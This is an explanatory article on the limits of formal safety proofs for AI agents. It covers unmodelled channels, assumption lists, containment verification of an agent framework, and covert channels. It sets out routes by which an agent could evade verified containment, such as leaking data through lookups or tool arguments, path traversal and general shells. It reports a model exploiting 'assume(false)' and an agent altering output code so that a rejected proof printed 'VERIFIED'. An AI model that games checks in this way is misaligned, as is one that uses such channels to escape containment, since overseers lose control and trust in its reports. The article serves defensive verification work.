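# Wrong formal models in verified AI safety: actions the model leaves out and false assumptions about what can be achieved

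## What a proof of safety says, and how a wrong model defeats it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as it should. A proof can cover every possible input, including the ones nobody thought to try, whereas testing covers only some. Over the past two decades, engineers have proved properties of operating-system kernels, encryption libraries and messaging software in this way, and some AI researchers want to do the same for AI systems.

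The engineers' theorems are about a formal model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that is precise enough to prove things about. A model usually consists of variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and it can be very short. *Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019) gives the example of a program that must return a list of words in sorted order. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. The resulting guarantee is a proved statement that the modelled system meets its specification under stated assumptions.

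People make mistakes in long proofs, so a program called a proof checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check is mechanical and fast. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with 470,000 lines of proof in the language Lean. Independent researchers checked them in times ranging from 212 seconds to 15 minutes, according to *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs*. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't have to read those lines. For a safety proof, though, a human still has to read the specification and the model, because checking the steps doesn't establish that either one matches the world.

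### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches, dating from 2024, that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines, in the same terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. For an AI system running a chemical plant, the world model might relate valve settings to temperature and pressure, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below some limit. The verifier would then have to show that the system's outputs never push the modelled pressure past that limit. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of failure.

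A safety proof for an AI system differs from ordinary software verification because it depends on a world model. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) notes that traditional software is correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas AI systems operate in environments that their designers only partly know. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, lists candidate world models ranging from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and says they are still hard to construct. It also says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that the methods of 2025 could not support strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Researchers disagree about whether any world model could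 be good enough for very capable AI.

One response is to have machines learn or write the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model along with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, and it cites work in which the error of such an abstraction can be measured. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes the world model a readable program that reproduces the declared dynamics exactly, so planning with it adds no error. On this account, any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, which turns raw observations into symbols. Someone still has to check both against reality. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use, since errors in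 observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### When a proof about the model carries over

Call the model M, the specification P and the real system W. A behaviour is one complete run of a system. Write B(M) for the set of all runs the model allows and B(W) for the set of all runs the real system can produce, and treat P as the set of acceptable runs. Real runs involve heat, voltages and the time on the clock, so comparing them with the model takes a translation. For a real run w, let d(w) be its description in the model's variables, with everything else dropped. The argument from model to reality then has three lines:

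1. B(M) ⊆ P. Every run of the model is acceptable. This is the theorem.
2. For every w in B(W), d(w) is in B(M). Every real run, described in the model's variables, is also a run of the model. This is the transfer condition.
3. Therefore, for every w in B(W), d(w) is in P.

A model that meets the transfer condition is an over-approximation: it allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Allowing too much is safe. If M contains runs that never happen in reality, the engineer has to prove them harmless as well, which costs effort and sometimes makes the proof impossible, but a proof that succeeds still covers W. Allowing too little is a different matter, because a real run missing from M is a run that the theorem does not cover. (At the extreme, a model that allows no runs at all satisfies every specification.)

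The third line is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns the description d(w), not w itself. If two real runs differ only in something the description omits, any specification written in the model's variables holds for both or for neither, even if one of them is a disaster. M therefore has to contain the variables that matter, and P has to mention them.

The transfer condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can violate it harmlessly. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses a proof by Narges Khakpour and colleagues that programs on one family of ARM processors cannot leak information to one another through registers or memory. ARM's manual marks some results as "UNKNOWN", meaning that they may vary from moment to moment and from chip to chip. The formal model always returns the same constant for them, so real chips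 have runs that the model lacks. Murray and van Oorschot think this hardly matters for isolation, because the manual forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing anything a program could not otherwise get at. But the same model could almost certainly be used to prove that a given instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which nobody should believe of a real processor. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the property being proved. Finding this one discrepancy required reading the definitions in a model of around 7,000 lines.

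The three lines work for properties of single runs, such as "the pressure never exceeds the limit", but not for secrecy, which is a comparison between runs. Secrecy requires that an observer see the same range of outputs whatever the secret is. Suppose the model allows a machine to output 0 or 1, either being possible for any secret, while the real machine always outputs the secret bit. Every real run is a run of the model, and the model satisfies secrecy, but the real machine leaks the secret. A secrecy proof therefore needs a tighter link between model and reality than inclusion. The link must ensure that the real system's choices, where the model leaves them open, do not depend on the secret.

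*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) is a recent machine-checked example of over-approximation in AI safety. Moon and Varshney leave the AI model unverified and prove properties of the agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns an AI agent's outputs into actions. In their proof, the AI is a procedure with an empty body that may return any value of a declared type, `Action`, at every step. This covers everything a real AI could do within that type, so the result holds however capable or badly motivated the AI is.

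The rest of their argument is a refinement, a proved relation that matches every step of a detailed system to an allowed step of a more abstract one. The two systems must start in related states. Each detailed step must have a matching abstract step with the same action and a related external event, and the two steps must end in related states. If the abstract step obeys the safety policy, the detailed step must obey it too. Applying this to each step in turn shows, by induction, that every step of every run obeys the policy. Moon and Varshney carried out this proof for PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework, using the verification language Dafny.

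Both systems in the refinement are mathematical objects. A short corollary extends the result to the deployed software, provided that each externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. The proof covers only values of `Action`, so if the agent can cause an effect outside that type, such as through a bug in the operating system, the guarantee doesn't apply to it. They acknowledge this limit and recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox.

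### Two modelled actions on a machine that offers three

In a toy example, an agent runs on a computer that holds a secret file K. The model has three variables: the agent's memory, a scratch folder, and "outside", which stands for everything that has reached any other computer. The specification is that "outside" never contains K.

| Action | Effect | In the model? |
|---|---|---|
| read | copies K into the agent's memory | yes |
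| save | copies the agent's memory into the scratch folder | yes |
| look up | asks a server on the internet for the address of a website whose name the agent chooses | no |

The proof takes two lines. At the start, outside is empty. Neither read nor save changes outside, so it is still empty after any number of steps in any order. The proof needs no premise about the agent's goals or intelligence, and a proof checker would accept it immediately.

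On the real machine, the agent reads K and then looks up a website name that spells out K. The request carries the name to another computer, so the secret leaks in two steps. Rechecking the proof would turn up no error, because the proof is valid. It doesn't rule out this leak because it covers only the runs in B(M), and the run "read, look up" isn't one of them.

When the engineer adds the third action to the model, the proof fails at that action, and she learns that something on the machine has to stop the lookups. An agent restricted to a fixed list of website names can still leak data, because each choice between two permitted names sends one bit. A more cautious engineer would have started with an action "anything else" that may change any variable in any way. She then cannot prove the specification until she has justified each restriction on "anything else", so an oversight tends to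 show up as a failed proof instead of a leak.

Suppose instead that the model had never contained the variable "outside", and that the specification required only that no file change except in the scratch folder. A lookup changes no file, so in the model's variables it is a step in which nothing changes, and most models allow such steps. The transfer condition holds and the specification is true of the real machine, but K still leaves. Adding the lookup action to the model would not help unless the variable it affects were added too.

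### Faulty proofs, wrong specifications and wrong models

Kumar describes a ladder with four levels. The top level is what people want the system to do, the second is the formal specification, the third is the formal model of the implementation, and the bottom is what the real system does. A proof connects the two middle levels. Errors can enter between any two adjacent levels, and the remedy depends on where they enter.

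A faulty proof doesn't show that the model satisfies the specification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major mathematical problem because Lean accepted most of his argument and flagged only a few errors. A few errors in an ordinary program may need only a few repairs, but a flagged step in a proof may be impossible to repair because the theorem is false. Requiring the checker to accept the whole proof removes nearly all the risk of a faulty proof, leaving only the risk of bugs in the checker itself.

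A wrong specification is one that a system can meet while behaving badly. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The instruction should have been to keep the floor clean. No proof can rule out this kind of error, because proving that a specification is desirable would require a formal definition of "desirable", and there isn't one.

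Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". When the model is wrong, φ is false, even if ψ is exactly what everyone wanted. The discussion below focuses mainly on two ways φ can be false.

One is an unmodelled channel, meaning that the system can affect the world or pass on information in a way its formal model does not represent. The lookup in the toy example is such a channel. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists possible physical channels for a computer with no network connection, including radio waves, vibrations and tiny changes in power draw.

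Careful people miss such channels too. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between the programs it separates. As Murray and van Oorschot recount, the team warned in its own paper that the proof might still hold if somebody moved the kernel to a new processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between programs. Within a month of the team writing that warning, Anna Lyons found a covert channel of this sort, a route by which one component passes information to another against policy, on the processor that the proof already covered. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state that tracks exclusive access to memory, and one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The hardware model left out that state because the kernel never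 used it, so the theorem remained correct despite the channel.

The other way is a false achievability assumption, a wrong premise about what can or cannot be achieved. A proof may assume that an adversary cannot do something, such as guess a key or measure how long a computation takes. The ARM proofs above make the timing assumption implicitly, because their model leaves out time and they therefore apply only to attackers who cannot observe it. A proof may also assume that the safe system can always do something, for example that a supervisor can always cut the network connection within a second of an alarm.

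A model can safely give the adversary more moves than it really has, because the extra moves only make the model more cautious. Giving the safe system extra moves is dangerous, because the proof becomes easier but may rely on a move that fails in practice. For example, if the model assumes that the alarm cuts the connection, and the connection stays up, the real system has entered a run that the model excluded. The advice to let the model allow too much therefore applies to what may go wrong, including the failure of each safeguard, and not to what the safeguards can accomplish.

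Kumar's own project has a small example. He specified a box for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions (here, finding the two prime factors of a number), and produced verified machine code from the specification. On each run the box either prints the answer and gives the AI no reward, or erases the answer and gives a reward if it was correct. The idea, from Stuart Armstrong, is that the AI then gains nothing by influencing readers. The box chooses between printing and erasing based on a random character, with even odds if that character is uniformly distributed. Kumar's specification covers the case in which no character arrives, but not the case in which the AI can predict the characters. The AI could then tell in advance which of its answers people would read.

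### Deductive claims about models, inductive claims about systems

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements, which follow logically from axioms and concern abstractions, from inductive statements, which concern the empirical world and rest on observation. "M satisfies P" is deductive. "This machine is secure" is inductive, and so is the transfer condition, because it refers to the real system W. Observation cannot refute a sound proof. Attacks such as Rowhammer and Spectre exploit hardware behaviour that models had left out, but they did not disprove any theorems. Because a proof concerns abstractions, it cannot establish on its own that a real system is safe.

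In the 1980s, the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing that because programs run on physical computers, no proof about an abstract program can guarantee what the computer will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument refutes only those who think verification makes testing unnecessary, and notes that E = mc² is also mathematics and has dramatic effects in the real world. The reply is fair, but physicists trust that equation because a century of measurements agrees with it. A formal model of an AI system and its surroundings needs the same kind of support before anyone relies on it.

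A proof does narrow the search for flaws. Gerwin Klein, who led the original seL4 verification, wrote in 2009 that it takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that an evaluator can concentrate on whether the assumptions are true. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* takes a similar view of AI. It says that once a system has been verified, an attacker has to exploit the gap between the specification and the world or use a side channel, meaning a physical or timing effect that reveals information about a computation. It therefore treats verification as one of several layers of defence.

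The public takes a proof to guarantee more than it does. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" and "bug free", although the project's own website explained why its proofs don't guarantee this. Even experts can take time to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he had needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

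## Write out everything the guarantee assumes

Most people who rely on a safety proof will never study its theorem closely, so somebody has to write down what it assumes. Murray and van Oorschot compare these assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, where people who don't read it can end up without cover. They add that few people outside certification labs have any incentive to check whether a proof's assumptions hold. The following steps turn the assumptions into a list that someone can check line by line.

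1. Restate the theorem in ordinary words, putting the definition of each technical term in place of the term.
2. List what the theorem ranges over (everything it covers with a "for every") and what it holds fixed.
3. List the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the real system but that the proof does not establish.
4. Sort the assumptions into conditions of deployment, limits on the attacker and facts about the domain.
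5. For each assumption, write down who checks it and what happens if it is false.

The classes in step 4 come from Murray and van Oorschot. A condition of deployment is something the operator controls. For example, seL4's proof that information does not leak between programs requires the operator to switch off the delivery of device interrupts, so device drivers have to repeatedly check their devices for events. A limit on the attacker, such as being unable to measure time, is outside the operator's control. Murray and van Oorschot keep it separate partly because of the moral hazard that anyone struggling with a proof can make it easier by assuming a weaker attacker. A fact about the domain is a property of the surroundings, such as the hardware behaving as its manual describes. The Rowhammer attack, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, shows that this assumption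 is often false.

Each class of assumption needs a different kind of evidence. An operator can check a deployment condition by inspecting the machine, and a script can repeat the check at every start. An assumed limit on the attacker needs an argument, because inspecting the machine can't reveal what attackers are capable of, and somebody has to revisit that argument as attackers improve. Assumptions about the domain need measurements.

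*Kairos* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that checks every file, network and control operation of an AI agent, and it states three assumptions. The first is that these channels are the agent's only connection to the outside, which an operator can arrange. The second is that the company running the AI model does not collude with an attacker, which is a limit on the attacker. The third is that the host computer and the monitor are correct, which is a fact about the domain. The second assumption is easy to overlook because *Kairos* counts the agent's connection to the model as internal even when the model runs on somebody else's servers. Running the model inside the monitored environment would make that assumption unnecessary.

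### The theorem behind containment verification

Moon and Varshney's containment verification, from May 2026, is a good proof to practise on because its theorem is short and they publish a trusted base. As described earlier, it models the AI as a source of arbitrary values of type `Action`.

They model the agent framework as a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

- a set S of states;
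- a set A of actions, which are the values the AI may return;
- a set E of boundary events, which stand for effects on the outside world;
- a starting state s⁰;
- a transition relation, which lists the possible steps. The notation s —a/e→ s′ means that when the AI returns action a in state s, the framework may emit event e and move to state s′.

The model must include at least one step for every state and action. Otherwise, an engineer could make a dangerous action look safe by leaving out its steps.

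A safety policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on a single step, such as "if e reads a file, the file is in the agent's workspace". When the framework rejects an action, the model still takes a step, but the event has no effect. The policy therefore constrains what the framework does to the outside world as well as what it records.

The refinement compares an abstract system M, which has a policy Π_M, with a more detailed system I, which has a policy Π_I. The engineer picks a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events, and then proves three conditions:

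- **R1.** R relates the two starting states.
- **R2.** Take any states s_M and s_I that R relates, and any step s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′ of the detailed system. The abstract system then has a step s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action, where R relates s_M′ to s_I′ and Q relates e_M to e_I.
- **R3.** For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies Π_M, then the detailed step satisfies Π_I.

The soundness theorem's one further premise is that every step of the abstract system satisfies Π_M, whatever actions the AI returns. The conclusion is that every step of the detailed system satisfies Π_I, again whatever actions the AI returns.

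Suppose the workspace is the folder `/work` and the AI asks to read `/etc/passwd`. A correct framework rejects the request, emits an event with no effect, and adds one to its step counter. The abstract system has a matching step. Now suppose the programmer forgot the check, so the detailed system emits a real read of `/etc/passwd`. The abstract system has no step that reads this file, so R2 fails if Q pairs each read with a read of the same file. An engineer might try to fix the proof by choosing a Q that pairs the read with "no effect", but then R3 fails because the abstract step satisfies its policy and the detailed step doesn't.

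Moon and Varshney include R and Q in their trusted base, which is more cautious than the theorem requires. The theorem's conclusion refers only to the detailed system and Π_I, so a badly chosen R or Q can make the proof fail but cannot make the conclusion false, unless Π_I is defined in terms of them. In step 3, a reviewer with limited time should therefore spend it on Π_I.

The theorem guarantees that the modelled framework never emits an event that breaks the policy, whatever actions the AI returns and in whatever order. It covers every sequence of actions, and therefore every AI, since an AI here is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. This includes AIs that act randomly, because each outcome of their random choices gives a sequence the theorem already covers. The theorem holds the `Action` type, the policy and the model of the framework fixed. That model does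 not represent timing, side channels, hardware or concurrency.

The corollary about deployed software also assumes effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney list ways this assumption could be false. The agent might reach Python functions directly, call code written in another language, or use file and network access that the process inherits from the machine. Concurrency effects, a bug in Python or the operating system, or a hardware fault could also make it false.

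These examples of effect exclusivity belong to all three classes of assumption. The absence of inherited network access is a condition of deployment, because an operator can remove that access. The assumption that the agent cannot find and exploit an unknown bug in the operating system is a limit on the attacker. This limit is doubtful, since in April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had allowed programs to gain extra privileges for nearly a decade. The absence of hardware faults is a fact about the domain. A single entry for "effect exclusivity" would leave nobody with a clear task, so the assumption list needs to split it up.

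### What the PocketFlow proof establishes

PocketFlow represents an agent's workflow as a graph and moves between nodes according to the actions it receives. Its interface has four action types. The policy permits a read only if the path is under the workspace folder, a tool call only if the tool is on a list, and a further step only while the step count is within a limit.

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications, models and refinement proofs, and had Dafny check them. They did four runs on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents before answering. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, but one safety condition held only because there was nothing to check. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that language models process).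 Dafny also translated the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

The final lemma guarantees that every recorded read satisfies `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`, every recorded tool call is in `allowed_tools`, and `step_count` never exceeds `max_steps`. Read literally, these clauses depend on several assumptions that are missing from the published trusted base.

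The lemma holds for any setting of the workspace folder, the tool list and the step limit. If the operator sets the workspace to `/`, the top folder of the disk, the lemma still holds, but the agent is allowed to read every file.

Judging by its name, `StartsWith` compares text. The path `/work/../etc/passwd` starts with `/work`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to `/etc/passwd`. A link inside the workspace that points outside it causes the same problem. Either some other code has to resolve paths before the check, or the sandbox has to hide the rest of the disk.

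The clause about tools doesn't restrict what the agent passes to them. If one of the permitted tools fetches web pages, the agent can leak a workspace file without breaking the policy by putting the file's contents in the addresses it requests, as in the earlier lookup example.

Finally, the framework has to send the AI text before the AI can return an action. If the AI runs on another company's servers, sending it is itself an outside effect, but the policy covers only reads, tool calls and steps. *Kairos* at least states the corresponding assumption.

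Someone who deployed PocketFlow because it was described as "formally verified" would be relying on all four assumptions. None of them is an error in the proof, and a demonstration on a minimalist framework doesn't need a production-quality policy.

### A shell command as an allowed action

A shell is a program that runs text commands, including ones that start other programs. Many AI agents have access to one because it lets them do almost anything a person could do at a keyboard. Moon and Varshney warn that an interface offering a general shell, or an `eval` function that runs any text as code, "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

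If we add an action `Shell(text)` and a matching event to PocketFlow, and the policy permits this event for every text, the theorem is still provable. The AI can then return the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints the forbidden file. The model treats this as a shell event, not a read event, so the clause about reads remains true even though the agent can read any file. Deleting files and opening network connections through the shell also count only as shell events in the model.

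A policy that instead permits only certain command texts doesn't guarantee what those commands do, because their effects depend on the shell, the installed programs and the files on the disk, none of which the model contains. For example, a policy that allows only `python report.py` is harmless until something changes `report.py`. The engineer would have to model most of the machine to prove anything useful about such commands.

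The same thing happens without a `Shell` action if somebody adds a tool called `run_command` to the list of permitted tools, so an assessor should read the tool list before the proof.

One sound approach is to assume that such commands can do anything. The verifier in *enclawed* (2026) checks scripts that extend what an AI assistant can do, and when it finds `eval` or a similar construct, it treats the script as capable of anything. For an agent with a general shell, the equivalent is to model each command as able to have any effect the sandbox allows. All the protection then comes from the sandbox, so the assumptions to list are the ones the sandbox depends on.

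### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of the seL4 kernel have published their assumptions for years, and their list is a useful standard for comparison. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take the following for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, as is a similar amount for other processors.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
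- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly, so that they don't affect the kernel's behaviour.
- No device that can write directly to memory misbehaves. The operator has to leave such devices out or have their drivers verified.
- The team found all the conditions under which its simplified picture of the kernel's own memory is accurate. The proof checker doesn't force this set of conditions to be complete.
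- The hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow.

The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker handled this proof correctly, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble.

The developers know that the assumption about information channels is false, because the model leaves out timing. Their confidentiality theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model. Their theorems about integrity and correct behaviour don't depend on this assumption. An assumption list should record which conclusions each assumption supports, so that a reader who learns that one assumption is false can tell which conclusions are affected.

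The list of assumptions has become shorter. The original report, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now checks the compiled code on supported processors. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archived version of the list, includes about 600 lines of assembly.

The proof checker helps keep the list of assumptions complete for the kernel's C code. *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, explains that people write down the kernel's entry points by hand, and the checker then requires a proof or an explicit assumption for every function those entry points call. If people forget one of these functions, the proof fails. No comparable check exists for the hardware or for how people use the kernel.

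The developers present their list as exhaustive, but it omits the requirement that interrupts be switched off, which Murray and van Oorschot describe as a condition of the information-flow theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with interrupts on, even if its users only want seL4 to keep programs out of each other's memory and don't mind leaks through interrupts. Murray and van Oorschot thought the existing theorem might contain a variant that would suit these users, but in 2018 nobody had proved it or knew how much work it would take.

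PocketFlow's guarantee depends on much more software outside its proof than seL4's does. The seL4 proofs cover the C code, and on some processors the compiled program, so most of what they assume concerns hardware and a small amount of low-level code. PocketFlow runs on Python, which runs on an ordinary operating system, and its proof covers neither. Its list of assumptions therefore has to include millions of lines of software as well as the hardware.

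### Trust manifests

A list of assumptions that people maintain by hand can fall behind the code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system that checks part of the list automatically. AI agents write all the system's code and proofs, and Philipp designed it not to rely on their honesty or competence.

Every piece of software in the system has a trust manifest that lists and justifies each place where a proof skips a step, each trusted program that reads input or prints results, and each tool whose output nothing checks. A separate program searches the code for skipped steps and rejects the software if they differ from those in the manifest. Skipped steps are a danger when AI writes the proofs. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the line `assume(false)` makes everything after it provable, and the developers of an earlier system saw a model learn to exploit this.

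The system also removes automated solvers from the trusted base. Verus turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called z3. The program passes if z3 reports that every formula is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violation of the specification exists. Unlike a "satisfiable" answer, which z3 can support with an example, an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to check. Philipp's agents extended z3 to output a certificate, a step-by-step justification of its answer, which verified checkers examine.

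The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. Two separately written checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a third chain of tools handled the 16 that involved bit-level arithmetic. The packages were 17 of Philipp's own examples and the three checkers, so the total isn't evidence of how the method would do on other people's code. In a second test, on a solver for search and optimisation problems, two checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

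Solver answers are worth checking. Philipp found that z3, in its default configuration, returns "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula about finite sets. Verus doesn't use that part of z3, so the error didn't affect the 20 packages. The trusted base of containment verification still includes the whole Dafny verifier, which also depends on a solver.

Philipp's trusted base is small compared with what the agents produced. They wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and a human has to review about 5,100 lines of specification. The base also contains compilers and several parsers (programs that read input files). If a parser misreads its input, a valid proof can be about the wrong problem. Philipp gave another solver, Sundance, a script that assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and reported a contradiction. A verified checker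 accepted its proof because x = 1 and x = 2 do contradict each other, but the script never assumed both at once.

Philipp also planted defects to see whether the system would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. For example, the search for skipped steps missed one that was split across two lines. In another case, an agent changed the code that prints results so that a checker could print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. The manifest listed that code as trusted, but nothing stopped an agent from changing it. Philipp closed the six gaps. However, the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle alter both a protected file and its manifest entry.

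A different weakness would remain even if the manifest were complete and every entry in it were true. The theorem about one of the checkers is:

accept(F, C) ⇒ no assignment satisfies F

Here F is a formula and C is a certificate. As Philipp points out, a checker that also copies its input to an extra output still satisfies this theorem, because the theorem covers only what acceptance implies. The search for skipped proof steps would not reveal the copying, because the proof skips no steps. If the formula described a weakness in a company's network, the leak could be serious, even though all the listed assumptions would still hold. Philipp did not build such a checker, but the conclusion follows from the form of the theorem. The restatement in step 1 should therefore include a list of effects that the theorem does not constrain. If any of them matter, the specification needs another clause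 to rule them out.

### The assumptions behind PocketFlow's guarantee

Somebody has to be responsible for checking each assumption on the list. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes components that a user has to trust, such as the signer's statement about a piece of software, from components that a user can rerun, such as a type checker or solver. Users can check the results of the second group themselves, although they still depend on those tools being correct.

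The list of assumptions should also include what happens if one is false. Murray and van Oorschot ask how much of a proof's value survives when one of its many assumptions fails, and they know of no way to measure it. For PocketFlow, a rough answer depends on what the failure lets the agent do. Some failures let it do something the policy doesn't cover, but reads, tool calls and steps that go through the framework still obey the policy. Others let the agent change the framework itself, and then no part of the guarantee is reliable.

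The table combines Moon and Varshney's trusted base and stated limitations with the assumptions that come from reading their lemma literally. The policy has its own row because it is a definition and doesn't belong to any of the three classes.

| Assumption | Class | Who checks it, and how | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no file, network or code access except through `Action` | Deployment | The operator inspects the sandbox settings and tries other routes | The agent gains effects outside the policy; if it can write to the framework's files, the guarantee is void |
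| The workspace, tool list and step limit are suitably narrow | Deployment | The operator reads the configuration | The lemma stays true but permits harmful actions |
| A path that starts with the workspace name leads to a file inside it | Deployment | A developer tests paths with dots and links; the operator hides other folders | The agent reads files outside the workspace |
| Every permitted tool is harmless whatever the agent passes to it | Deployment | A reviewer reads each tool's code and removes general shells | The agent can do anything the tool can do |
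| The company running the AI does not misuse the text it receives | Attacker | The operator reviews the contract, or runs the AI locally | Workspace contents may reach an attacker |
| The agent cannot exploit bugs in Python, the operating system or the sandbox | Attacker | A security team applies updates and commissions attacks | The agent may take over the framework, which voids the guarantee |
| Nobody can learn secrets from timing or other side channels | Attacker | A security team measures what an observer could learn | Secrets leak, but the rules on reads, tools and steps still hold |
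| The code between the AI and the framework supplies only values of type `Action` | Domain | A reviewer reads this code and tests it with malformed output | The framework may behave in ways the proof does not cover |
| The running program behaves like the model, including when several things happen at once | Domain | A tester compares the two under load | The program may break the policy |
| Dafny's verifier, solver and compiler are correct | Domain | A second team rechecks the proof with other tools and tests the Python code | The lemma may be false, or true only of the code before translation |
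| The hardware works as its manual describes | Domain | The operator relies on the manufacturer's tests and its own | Any part of the guarantee may fail |
| The policy expresses what people want | Definition | Someone who knows the intended use reads every clause | The framework reliably enforces the wrong rule |

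## Find the channels the model leaves out

PocketFlow's guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through `Action`. Checking an assumption like this requires looking for unintended channels. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to the program's owner. An operating system can block obvious leaks, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's folder. Others are harder to block. The owner has to receive a bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. If the system doesn't let anyone write to a file while another program is reading it, the service can signal by opening and closing a file that the owner keeps trying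 to write to. It can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, which makes the owner's other programs run faster or slower.

Cutting the service off from all other programs would stop these leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He proposed that the customer determine everything the service puts into such channels, including the bill, which the owner could accept or reject. To do this, the customer needs a list of the channels. Lampson worked from the examples he could think of, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

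### A full disk as a signal

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Jonathan Millen recalls learning about covert channels while working at MITRE, a US research organisation, on an experimental kernel for data at several levels of secrecy. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, under which a process may not read data above its own security level or write data below it. Then, in a meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota.

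To send a 1, the high-level process creates files until the quota is full. To send a 0, it leaves some room. The low-level process reads the bit by trying to create a file and checking for an error. Neither process breaks the Bell–LaPadula rules, because those rules protect files and the quota isn't a file. The kernel is also working as designed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so looking for coding errors is a poor way to find them. Millen reports that the security expert Bob Morris answered "Yes" when the question of real malicious use of covert channels came up at a workshop.

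The disk quota is a storage channel, in which one process changes something the machine stores and another detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay. For example, when two processes take turns on one processor, the sender can take a long turn for a 1 and a short turn for a 0, while the receiver times its wait. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government manual, Gligor (1993) keeps the two categories but sees no fundamental difference between them. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two processes coordinate by watching a clock instead of changing a stored value.

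Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, has a story about a demonstration of a timing channel. Whatever someone typed into one process came out of another a little later, with a few letters replaced by X. The storyteller concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because whether one process has to wait for it can depend on what the other does.

### Noninterference

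Rules about files are too weak to exclude the quota channel. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stronger property, noninterference, which requires that a process receive the same outputs it would have received if another process had done nothing.

Gligor's version of the definition treats the system as a machine that takes inputs from processes and returns outputs. Let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from process Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y receives in response to that last input. Let w/X be the same sequence with every input from process X deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such w,

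Y(w) = Y(w/X)

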